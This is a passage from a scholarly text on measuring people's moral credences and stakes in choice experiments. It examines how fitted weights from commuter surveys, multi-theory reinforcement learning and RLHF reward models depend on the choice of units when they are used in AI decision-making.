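An analyst could also give respondents a reason to believe or doubt a theory and see whether its weight changes. A respondent's choices before and after cannot reveal her credence by themselves, but measuring the stakes both times helps to interpret the change. If $t$ is the number of lives she trades against a broken rule, then

$$\Delta \ln t = \Delta \ln \frac{p}{1-p} + \Delta \ln k$$

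where $\Delta$ is the change between the two measurements. Suppose her $k$ stays at 9 while $t$ falls from 3 to 1.5. Her credence has then fallen from 0.25 to 0.14. If $k$ falls to 6 over the same period, her odds have dropped only from 1/3 to 1/4 and her credence from 0.25 to 0.20, and the rest of the change comes from thinking that breaking a rule matters less.

Many moral arguments could affect both quantities. The claim that killing one person to save others uses him as a mere tool is a reason to believe the rule-based theory, and it also makes the killing seem worse if the theory is correct. Testimony might separate the two better. The analyst could tell respondents, if it is true, that most people who have studied the two theories for years came to favour one of them, without saying why. Respondents may still guess what the experimenter expects and adjust their answers to match, so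 a comparison group should read something similar about an unrelated question.

If such evidence changes the weight but not the stakes, the weight probably reflects belief in part. A weight that doesn't change could still reflect belief, because a respondent might ignore the evidence out of stubbornness or find it weak.

### Commitment to a theory and the Conflict model

Theisen found that philosophers had written a great deal about how people should choose when they are unsure about morality, but that models of how people do choose were largely missing. Psychologists have mostly studied how sensitive people are to different moral reasons. In the CNI model, which Gawronski and colleagues published in 2017, consequences determine an answer with probability $C$. If they do not, norms determine it with probability $N$. If neither does, the respondent guesses, choosing inaction with probability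 $I$, which measures a general preference for inaction.

Suppose a norm forbids a harmful act. If the act's benefits exceed its costs, the probability that a respondent chooses it is $C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$. If the costs exceed the benefits, consequences and the norm both count against the act, and the probability is $(1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$. The difference between the two probabilities is $C$. If $C$ is 0.3, $N$ is 0.5 and $I$ is 0.6, she chooses the act 44% of the time when its benefits exceed its costs and 14% when its costs exceed its benefits.

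$C$ and $N$ are probabilities, so the analyst does not have to decide how many lives equal one broken rule. But $C$ would presumably be larger if the act saved fifty people instead of five, and it resembles a class share more than a credence. Theisen objects that models of this kind cannot separate how certain a person is of a moral reason from how important she thinks it is.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, extend the CNI model to represent people who are torn between consequences and norms. In the original model, whenever consequences influence a response, they determine it. In the Conflict model, a respondent may notice that consequences and norms disagree. She then either skips the question or settles the conflict, in favour of consequences with probability $C/(C+N)$. With the numbers above, that probability is 0.375. It resembles a normalized weight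 and is ambiguous in the same way, since either more belief in consequentialist reasons or higher stakes could raise it.

They also measured which moral view people would defend. In their first experiment, 787 people completed two sessions a week apart, each with twelve dilemmas. After answering, participants read about two fictional participants who had done the same task, one answering as a utilitarian and the other as a deontologist, and who criticized each other. The real participants said whether they found each criticism compelling and decided whose work deserved approval, which determines whether a worker on the platform gets paid.

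A latent class analysis of these verdicts divided participants into four groups. The largest group (54%) sided with the deontologist throughout, and 22% sided with the utilitarian. Another 10% rejected harm as a means to saving others but accepted it as a side effect, in line with the traditional doctrine of double effect. The remaining 14% leaned towards neither side but held that people have a duty to make altruistic sacrifices for strangers.

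These commitments were related to participants' own choices. When the harm was a means, the deontological group had a higher $N$ and a lower $C$ than the utilitarian group, and adding the groups to the Conflict model improved its predictions. But the distinction between means and side effects influenced the choices of all four groups, even though only one group endorsed it when judging others. Participants also judged the fictional workers after answering the dilemmas, so some may have been defending their own choices. Because they had to approve one worker or the other, someone barely inclined towards deontology could give the same verdict as someone certain of it.

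In a third experiment, 605 people reported after each answer how torn they felt and how confident they were. The more torn they felt, the more likely they were to have skipped the question. So confidence was related to whether people chose at all, but they were reporting confidence in a single answer, not in a theory. Someone could be certain that utilitarianism is correct but unsure about a case because the consequences are hard to weigh, or have no settled theory but be sure that a particular killing is wrong.

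Theisen's own studies examined whether ordinary people think about moral uncertainty as philosophers do. With Markus Germar, he found that people's uncertainty about moral cases has two dimensions, which closely match the distinction between doubt about facts and doubt about values. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask about doubt over values alone. Another study tested whether people share philosophers' assumption that moral questions have correct answers, and found discrepancies between the two groups' views. A respondent who rejects that assumption may still give a percentage when asked how likely a theory is to be correct, but it would be hard to say what the percentage measures. With James Andow, Theisen found that people did not regard moral ignorance as an excuse for wrongdoing. He thinks this casts doubt on whether people believe moral uncertainty should affect decisions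 at all. If they don't, their stated confidence may have little to do with their choices.

He also suggests that everyday doubt is usually about how much one moral requirement matters compared with another, not about which whole theory is correct. A respondent might think a broken rule is equally likely to be as bad as losing one life or as bad as losing five. The average is three lives, so if she maximizes expected choiceworthiness, she makes the same choices as everyone else in the running example. The analyst should ask her for a range of exchange rates and how likely each one is, because a question about her confidence in utilitarianism would not measure her doubt.

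The same difficulty affects studies that offer compromises. Guzmán and colleagues gave people options between the utilitarian and deontological extremes, such as sacrificing some people to save some others, and found that many preferred them. As Theisen points out, people may choose a compromise because they believe it is right or because they are unsure which extreme is right. Researchers could follow up by asking people whether they would still choose the compromise if they learned that one of the two theories was correct.

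### Ties, strength and "both wrong"

Letting people say that they are torn or indifferent can also make ordinary comparisons more informative. Flanigan and Si simulated people with five priorities who had to choose even then. In those cases the simulated people tossed a coin, followed their most important priority or chose the candidate most like themselves. The errors in the estimated weights reached between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. On average these errors hardly affected the fitted model's decisions, but in the worst cases the decisions lost between 17% and 39% of the value at stake.

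When the simulated people were moderately indecisive and could report indecision, the total error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014. The error was 0.16 when people were forced to choose and their answers had exactly the kind of noise the model expected, and 0.34 when the learner discarded every question that people could not decide. Letting people distinguish a tie from a conflict, instead of just answering "can't decide", hardly improved the results.

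Real people may not report indecision so faithfully. In a second experiment by Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, one group of participants read that people typically skip at most 10% of hard cases, while another read that people skip at least 25% and that skipping is better than a mistaken answer. The first group skipped 2% of the dilemmas that set consequences against norms, and the second skipped 13%. An analyst who treats every skipped question as a balanced conflict would draw different conclusions about the two groups because their instructions differed.

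When one person's coefficients are half the size of another's, asking both how strongly they prefer an option could help show whether the difference comes from noise or lack of concern. If they report equally strong preferences in the same dilemmas, and use the scale in the same way, the smaller coefficients are more likely to reflect inconsistent choices. Letting respondents say that both acts are wrong would add information that a comparison cannot provide, because a wrong common to both acts cancels out of the difference between them. It could also reveal that the analyst has described the theories poorly. Refraining breaks no rule in the pure rule-based theory, so a respondent who calls both diverting and refraining wrong does not fully accept that theory as the analyst wrote it.

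None of these answers separates credence from scale, because they all express a respondent's overall judgment.

Some moral priorities do not show up in comparisons of single cases. Suppose a programme will give two equally valuable goods to two people, one of whom is the respondent's relative. She gives equality a weight of 0.9 and loyalty to family a weight of 0.1. Equality requires that each person get one good, but it does not settle who should get the first. If she decides about each good without knowing where the other will go, loyalty is her only reason to prefer either person, so she picks her relative both times. A model fitted to her answers would give the relative both goods. By her own weights, that policy scores 0.10, while giving one good to each person scores 0.95.

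Flanigan and Si prove that even unlimited comparisons are compatible with any weight of at least 0 but less than 1 for priorities whose reasons cancel out in this way. They show that a requirement to treat like cases alike can be such a priority. They propose asking people for their priorities first and interpreting the comparisons in light of them. The analyst would then at least know that the principle exists.

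### A design for the vehicle dilemma

A study of credence in the running example could combine these methods. It would first describe utilitarianism, the rule-based theory and the moderate theory in plain words and test whether respondents can say what each implies. Respondents would then state their confidence in each theory, with "none of these" as a further option. Half would do so a week before the dilemmas and half a week after, so the analyst could see whether people adjust their confidence to fit their choices. The dilemmas would vary lives and rules independently, repeat some questions and let people say they cannot decide.

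For a respondent who takes only the two pure theories seriously, the questions supply these equations:

| What the respondent does | What her answer should equal | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trades lives against one broken rule in ordinary dilemmas | $pk/(1-p)$ | 3 |
| Compares prospects when the rule-based theory has a stated chance of 1/4 | $k/3$ | 3 |
| Compares prospects when the stated chance is 1/2 | $k$ | 9 |
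| Compares prospects when the stated chance is 3/4 | $3k$ | 27 |
| States her confidence in the rule-based theory | $p$ | 25% |

The three comparisons of prospects all give a $k$ of 9. Together with the three lives from the ordinary dilemmas, this gives a credence of 0.25, which matches her stated confidence. If her answers about prospects only narrowed $k$ to between 6 and 13.5, the credence would lie between 0.33 and 0.18.

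There are five equations and only two unknowns, so the answers can conflict. If she had stated 40% instead, then with a $k$ of 9 she should trade 9 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 6 lives against a broken rule, but she trades 3. She may have overstated her confidence or exaggerated the stakes when she thought about strange hypothetical cases, or she may not maximize expected choiceworthiness. The analyst should report the disagreement instead of choosing whichever number looks most reasonable.

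Later, a randomly chosen half of the respondents would receive evidence for utilitarianism, and everyone would answer again. If the evidence halved this respondent's odds on the rule-based theory, her rate of exchange should fall to 1.5, her stated confidence should fall from 25% to 14%, and her answers about prospects should stay the same. If her rate of exchange fell but her stated confidence did not, the analyst would have reason to doubt that her stated confidence reflects the belief that guides her choices.

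The analyst measures $k$ in imagined cases with stated chances. Even if every prediction came true, the interpretation would still depend on the respondent using the same $k$ when she relies on her own beliefs. Suppose that in ordinary dilemmas she counted a broken rule as 18 lives and acted on odds of 1 to 6, a credence of 14%, while stating a credence of 25%. She would still trade three lives against a broken rule. If the evidence halved both the odds she acted on and the odds she stated, she would trade 1.5 lives and state 14%. All her answers would match those of a respondent who acted on the credence she stated.

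## Using fitted weights in an AI system's decisions

Much of the research on moral choices is intended for use in AI systems. Flanigan and Si list projects that fit models to people's comparisons so that an algorithm can decide how a driverless car behaves, who receives a kidney or which food bank gets a donation. A system that acts on fitted weights also relies on the comparison of value built into them, whether or not its designers know they made one.

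### Three classes of Dutch commuters

Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), the Dutch researchers who used a latent class model for transport choices, also gave the model to an imagined AI system that makes policy for a whole society. *Computer Says I Don’t Know* uses data from a 2017 experiment in which 99 regular car commuters each supported or opposed 16 road policies, making 1,584 choices in all. Every policy raised or lowered each of four things: vehicle tax by €300 a year, commuting time by 20 minutes per working day, serious traffic injuries by 100 a year and traffic deaths by 5 a year. The 16 policies covered every combination of increases and decreases.

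Martinho and colleagues wanted a machine that was uncertain about morality, and they started from the formula for expected choiceworthiness. They replaced the choiceworthiness of an action with its utility for a class of respondents. They also redefined the credence in a theory as the share of the population that adheres to it. The machine's score for a policy $a$ is then

$$V(a) = \sum_t P(t)\,V_t(a)$$

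where $P(t)$ is the share of class $t$ and $V_t(a)$ is the policy's utility for that class. They fitted models with one to four classes. The usual statistical criterion still favoured four classes over three, but they judged four too many to interpret and settled on three:

| | Financially-driven | Want-it-all's | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Coefficient for €300 more tax | −2.56 | −0.967 | −1.02 |
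| Coefficient for 20 more minutes | −0.119 | −0.328 | −1.72 |
| Coefficient for 100 more serious injuries | −0.209 | −1.92 | −0.745 |
| Coefficient for 5 more deaths | −0.561 | −1.41 | −0.36 |

The paper treats each column of coefficients as a moral theory with several dimensions, but does not equate any class with deontology, consequentialism or another named theory. Even calling a column a moral theory is doubtful, because the questions told respondents that the changes in tax and travel time would apply to everyone "including yourself". A vote for lower tax may therefore express self-interest rather than a moral view.

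Martinho and colleagues tested whether moral uncertainty made a difference by comparing this machine with a "morally certain" one that used the one-class model. The two machines ranked the 16 policies identically. The researchers then generated 5,000 random pairs of policies with intermediate values, and the machines' choices differed for 85 of them. They took these differences as a sign that moral uncertainty matters, and argued that in general we should prefer the uncertain machine's decisions.

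The two machines rarely disagreed because both use a weighted sum of tax, time, injuries and deaths. The uncertain machine averages the three classes, so it decides exactly as a machine would if it were certain of one theory with the averaged coefficients. Ignoring the minus signs, those coefficients are 1.20 for tax, 0.60 for time, 1.43 for injuries and 1.07 for deaths. The published utilities imply that the one-class model's coefficients are 0.98, 0.52, 1.11 and 0.79, which are nearly proportional to the averaged ones.

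### Utilities measured in noise

Martinho and colleagues' formula adds up utilities instead of votes, so it needs a common unit. They wrote that the framework they built on avoids objections about incomparable theories because it treats moral uncertainty as a voting problem, but their formula doesn't use votes. Its unit comes from the model's default assumption that the random part of utility has the same spread in every class. A utility of 1 in each class therefore means a fixed amount relative to that class's response noise, and averaging the classes treats these amounts as equal in value.

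The effect is easiest to see in policies 3 and 14, which both shorten the commute and increase deaths. Policy 3 lowers tax and raises injuries, while policy 14 raises tax and lowers injuries. Compared with policy 3, policy 14 costs each car owner €600 more a year and prevents 200 serious injuries a year. The published utilities for the three classes are:

| | Financially-driven | Want-it-all's | Efficient |
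|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 3 | 1.390 | −0.515 | 2.875 |
| Policy 14 | −3.312 | 1.391 | 2.325 |
| Policy 3 minus policy 14 | 4.702 | −1.906 | 0.550 |

The utilities include a constant for each class that is the same for every policy, so it cancels in the last row. Weighting that row by the unrounded shares gives

$$0.138 \times 4.70 - 0.646 \times 1.91 + 0.215 \times 0.55 = -0.46$$

and the machine chooses policy 14. If we multiply the utilities of the financially-driven class by $f$, the total reaches zero when

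$$f = \frac{0.646 \times 1.91 - 0.215 \times 0.55}{0.138 \times 4.70} \approx 1.7$$

Multiplying this class's utilities by more than 1.7 makes the machine choose policy 3. That would be the right correction if the random part of utility were more than 1.7 times as large in this class as in the other two. The class contains about fourteen people, and multiplying their utilities by 1.7 has the same effect as moving about eight of the other respondents into it.

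The noise can also change the decision directly. If these fourteen people had wanted the same things but answered twice as consistently, their coefficients would have doubled and the machine would have chosen policy 3.

The next table repeats the calculation with other units. Equal variance divides each class's utilities by their standard deviation over the 16 policies (2.63, 2.59 and 2.16), and equal range divides them by their range over the same policies (6.90, 9.25 and 7.69). The last three rows use something that all the classes care about as the common measure.

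| Unit for each class | Financially-driven | Want-it-all's | Efficient | Weighted total | Chosen policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response noise, as published | 4.70 | −1.91 | 0.55 | −0.46 | 14 |
| Equal variance | 1.79 | −0.74 | 0.25 | −0.17 | 14 |
| Equal range | 0.68 | −0.21 | 0.07 | −0.02 | 14 |
| €300 of tax | 1.84 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.90 | 14 |
| 5 deaths | 8.38 | −1.35 | 1.53 | 0.62 | 3 |
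| 100 serious injuries | 22.50 | −0.99 | 0.74 | 2.63 | 3 |

Policy 14 wins by the equivalent of about €270 a year with tax as the measure, and barely wins with equal ranges. With injuries as the measure, policy 3 wins easily, but almost all of its lead comes from dividing by the financially-driven class's injury coefficient of −0.209, which has a standard error of 0.288. The true coefficient could well be zero, in which case injuries could not serve as a measure for that class. This result is therefore a poor reason to choose policy 3. The class's coefficient for deaths is also imprecise, at −0.561 with a standard error of 0.298.

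Using deaths as the common measure gives extra influence to people who respond little to deaths, even if a death is equally bad whichever class is judging it. Dividing by their small coefficient for deaths makes all their other concerns large. Using tax instead reduces the weight of the class that cares most about tax, because its concerns are divided by a large coefficient.

Economists face the same problem when they add up the well-being of different people. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, define utilities as comparable when a single unit measures them all, for instance if one more unit of some good raises everyone's utility by the same number. They prove that different common units generally produce different utilitarian rankings, and conclude that a planner needs further economic or ethical grounds to choose among these units. The commuters' utilities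 are linear in all four consequences, so any of the four that every class dislikes could be the unit.

Many of the machine's decisions do not depend on the choice of units. The published rank correlations imply that all three classes agree on 74 of the 120 possible pairs of policies, and no rescaling could reverse those. In each of the other 46 pairs, suitable units could put either policy first. Scaling to equal variance or equal range leaves the whole published ranking unchanged, while measuring in tax reverses 4 pairs, in deaths 9 and in injuries 11.

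### Agents that learn from several theories

Martinho and colleagues estimated utilities from choices, but a designer can also specify them directly. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) did this in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* for agents that learn by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. They gave each moral theory its own reward function, and the designer set the credences from personal belief or a survey of the people concerned.

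Their simplest test was a small grid world in which the agent can redirect a trolley from $X$ people towards one bystander. Utilitarianism scores doing nothing as $-X$ and redirecting as −1. Deontology scores doing nothing as 0 and redirecting as −1. Ecoffet and Lehman then made a "boosted" version of deontology that scores redirecting as −10 and has the same preferences. If the credence in deontology is $c$ and its penalty for redirecting is $k$, an agent that maximizes expected choiceworthiness redirects the trolley when

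$$(1-c)(X-1) > c\,k$$

With a credence of 0.5 in each theory, the agent redirects when $X$ is above 2 in the original version and above 11 in the boosted one. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, $X$ ranged from 1 to 10, so the boosted agent would never redirect at that credence. They argue that there is no fact of the matter about which version is correct.

They therefore looked for decision rules that satisfy "Proportional Say", their version of the equal-say principle. It treats the credence in a theory as the fraction of an imagined electorate that favours that theory, and gives every voter the same budget of votes.

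In their first method, Nash voting, each theory has a learning agent that spends the theory's budget on votes for or against actions. Multiplying a theory's rewards by ten doesn't increase its budget, but the method has other faults. In a single trolley dilemma, both agents spend their whole budget, so the theory with the higher credence wins however many people are in danger. When an episode contained two dilemmas and the agents had no information about the stakes in the second, they saved some of their budget, and the number of people affected the outcome.

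Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In another test, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley (−1 for utilitarianism, −4 for deontology), redirect it towards two people (−2 and −1) or do nothing ($-X$ and 0). Redirecting is a reasonable compromise if $X$ is large and the credences are similar, but Nash voting never selected it, apart from minor artefacts.

Their other method, variance voting, did choose it. This method rescales the total reward each theory expects after an action so that every theory has the same variance, averaged over the situations the agent meets. It gave the same results for ordinary and boosted deontology. However, its decisions depended on options the agent would never take. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology, the agent did nothing in many cases where it had previously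 redirected the trolley.

A simplified calculation shows why, treating the dilemma as one decision with $X$ spread evenly from 1 to 10. Without the doomsday option, the standard deviation is 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. With ten people on the track, redirecting gains 9/2.6 = 3.5 on utilitarianism and loses 1/0.5 = 2 on deontology, so with equal credences the agent redirects. With the doomsday option, the standard deviations are about 140 and 4.5. The gain falls to 0.06 and the loss to 0.22, so the agent lets the trolley hit ten people. A machine that uses this rule could therefore change its behaviour because an engineer added a harmful option that every theory rejects.

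Designers can avoid units altogether by having the agent pick a theory at random, with each theory's probability equal to its credence, and follow the one it picks. As Ecoffet and Lehman point out, this also rules out compromises, and if the agent draws a theory at every step, even one with a credence of 0.1% will eventually determine what it does. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) instead ranks theories by priority. This removes the need for an exchange rate between theories of different rank, but the smallest gain on the higher theory then outweighs any loss on the lower one. If two theories have the same rank, the planner needs another method to choose between them.

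Ecoffet and Lehman mention that designers could also assume that a common scale exists but is hard to find. They could then ask experts for comparable values, or ask them what the agent should do under moral uncertainty and work out the scale from their answers. Ecoffet and Lehman also trained their agents under many different credences, so a designer can change the credences later without retraining. This would also let a designer see how the agent's behaviour changes when one theory's weight rises.

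### Credences that vary from one action to another

Szabo and Modgil adjust the credences to the machine's situation. These credences represent proportions of people and come from simulated dilemmas. Szabo and Modgil leave aside how to assign choiceworthiness scores. In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital under military blockade can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient. Utilitarianism favours the insulin if the blockade continues, but the robot has too little time and computing power to predict well whether it will.

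The initial credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. One of their rules lowers the utilitarian credence to 0.2 when the robot evaluates saving the insulin and leaves it at 0.6 when the robot evaluates saving the patient. Saving the insulin scores 1 on utilitarianism and 0 on deontology, and saving the patient scores 0 and 3. The expected scores are

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$$

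so the robot saves the patient. But it would have done so without the adjustment, since the scores would then have been 0.6 and 1.2. The deontological score of 3 settles the matter. If it were 1, the robot would save the insulin with the initial credences and the patient with the adjusted ones. Whether the adjustment changes the decision therefore depends on the numbers that Szabo and Modgil set aside.

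Letting credences differ between actions also makes the zero point matter. In a second example, both theories prefer the left-hand room:

| | Credence for left room | Value of left room | Credence for right room | Value of right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |

Act utilitarianism judges each act by its consequences. Under two-level utilitarianism, an agent normally follows rules but calculates consequences when no rule applies. The robot goes right because the expected value is 2.61 for the right room and 2.2 for the left, although going left is better under both theories. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They argue that the result shows the limits of ignoring context and need not be a mistake.

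Changing the zero point removes the reversal. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's values, they become 1 and 0, and the theory still ranks the rooms in the same order and by the same margin. The expected value is then 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. With fixed credences, the subtraction would lower both rooms' expected values equally, but here it lowers the left room's by 0.4 × 3 and the right room's by 0.87 × 3. A designer who uses action-specific credences therefore has to justify each theory's zero as well as its unit.

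### Rewards learned from many people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train language models, raises the same problem on a much larger scale. People compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward function to their comparisons, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high rewards. The reward function usually comes from a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when people disagree, such a model can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for combining individual preferences, although nobody chose it for that purpose. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that language models trained with a popular variant of the method follow the Borda count, which scores an answer by how often it wins comparisons.

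Some researchers prefer to maximize the sum or average of users' utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) bases this on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If individuals and society both obey the axioms of expected utility, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by the sum of individuals' utilities. But treating people symmetrically has a definite meaning only when their utilities are in comparable units, so the theorem gives developers a reason to add utilities but doesn't determine how to scale each person's utilities.

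Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, state their assumption about units openly. Every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and every user has the same inverse temperature $\beta$. They then measure a training method by its distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. If each user gives only one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

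$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

For an inverse temperature of 5 this is 2.5, so for some populations every method achieves only about 40% of the best average, even with unlimited data. A method that looks for answers that win majority comparisons comes close to this limit. The standard method can do far worse when training must keep the model close to its original version.

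These results depend on the shared inverse temperature. In Gölz and colleagues' model, a more decisive user is assumed to have stronger preferences. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead borrows Fiebig and colleagues' model of varying noise. It fits one reward function for everyone and lets the consistency of people's answers vary with their characteristics, so a more decisive user counts as more rational. A developer who switched from one model to the other would change how much influence the same users have.

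Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, keep groups of people separate instead of averaging across them. They ask people which of two courses of action they prefer overall and which better serves each of several values. From the answers they learn a reward for each value, shared by the whole society, and weights that sum to 1 for each cluster of people. They then train one policy per cluster. This extends a method for single decisions from *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025).

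Giving each cluster its own policy removes the need to compare clusters. The weights within a cluster still depend on the units of the rewards, as in any weighted sum. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues judge each cluster by how well it reproduces people's rankings, which stay the same if the weights are adjusted to match a change in units. Their approach suits a personal assistant, which can serve each user according to her cluster. It doesn't help with a road policy, because the same policy applies to everyone.

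### Shares as a division of influence

A defender of class shares can accept that they are not credences. On this view, a machine that makes public decisions should give each outlook in society influence in proportion to the number of people who hold it, rather than have to guess which moral theory is correct. A share of 0.65 is the right number for that purpose even if nobody in the class has any moral doubts. Martinho and colleagues come close to this view when they describe the machine's uncertainty as a representation of society's moral diversity.

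This is the best reason for using the shares. It also meets the objection that we owe fairness to people, not to theories, because the shares here are proportions of people. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* gave utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics equal credences on weaker grounds, partly because roughly equal proportions of philosophers endorsed consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics in a survey (32%, 31% and 37%). It isn't obvious why a machine that serves the public should divide influence among theories according to philosophers' opinions.

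The commuters were roughly representative of people who regularly drive to work in the Netherlands. Weighting the classes by their shares is therefore fair to the commuters at most, because the policies would also affect how many cyclists, pedestrians and children are injured.

Even with the right people in the sample, the defence still requires a unit for measuring the classes' utilities. A class's influence on the machine depends on its share of the population multiplied by the size of its utilities. If we measure that size by the standard deviation over the 16 policies, the three classes have 15%, 67% and 19% of the influence, close to their population shares. The published average therefore happens to divide influence fairly by this measure, but the method doesn't ensure this. If the financially-driven class had answered twice as consistently, its influence would have risen to 25% with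 no change in its membership or values.

Adding classes can also change their influence. Three classes describe the commuters better than one, so the three-class model attributes less of the variation in their answers to noise, and its averaged coefficients are 15% to 35% larger than those in the one-class model. If an analyst splits one class into two more uniform ones, its members may gain influence relative to everyone else merely because the model fits them better.

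The defender has to decide whether strong concerns should count for more than weak ones. If not, the machine can count votes and needs no unit for comparing concerns. The fitted model predicts that 36% of the commuters would choose policy 3 over policy 14 in a direct vote, so policy 14 would win. If strong concerns should count for more, the machine needs a measure of how much each group has at stake. Response noise is a bad measure because people who answer inconsistently may still care strongly. Equal variance is a possible compromise, but the defender would have to say which policies to calculate it over and why everyone should have the same total stake in them.

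### What a study should report

Readers can check the comparison of value in a study if the researchers publish the following:

- The unnormalized coefficients with their standard errors, and the exchange rates they imply. The commuters' coefficients imply that the financially-driven class would accept about €24 more tax a year to prevent 100 serious injuries, the Want-it-all's €596 and the Efficient class €219. The first amount has a standard error of about €34, which warns readers not to use injuries as the common measure.
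- The unit in which each theory or class enters the final sum, with the reason for choosing it. "The software's default" is an acceptable answer if it is true, because readers then know that nobody has defended the comparison.
- A separate measure of response noise for each class. The commuters saw each of the 16 policies once, so the data contain no repeated question. Repeating a few of them would have shown how consistently the financially-driven respondents answered.
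- The machine's decisions under several normalizations, including ones that the researchers reject, and the number of decisions on which every class agrees.
- The factor by which each theory's or class's utilities would have to change to reverse an important decision. For policies 3 and 14, the factor is 1.7 for the financially-driven class, 0.63 for the Want-it-all's and 4.9 for the Efficient class. A reader who suspects that one group's answers are twice as noisy as another's can then tell that the choice of policy 14 is not secure.
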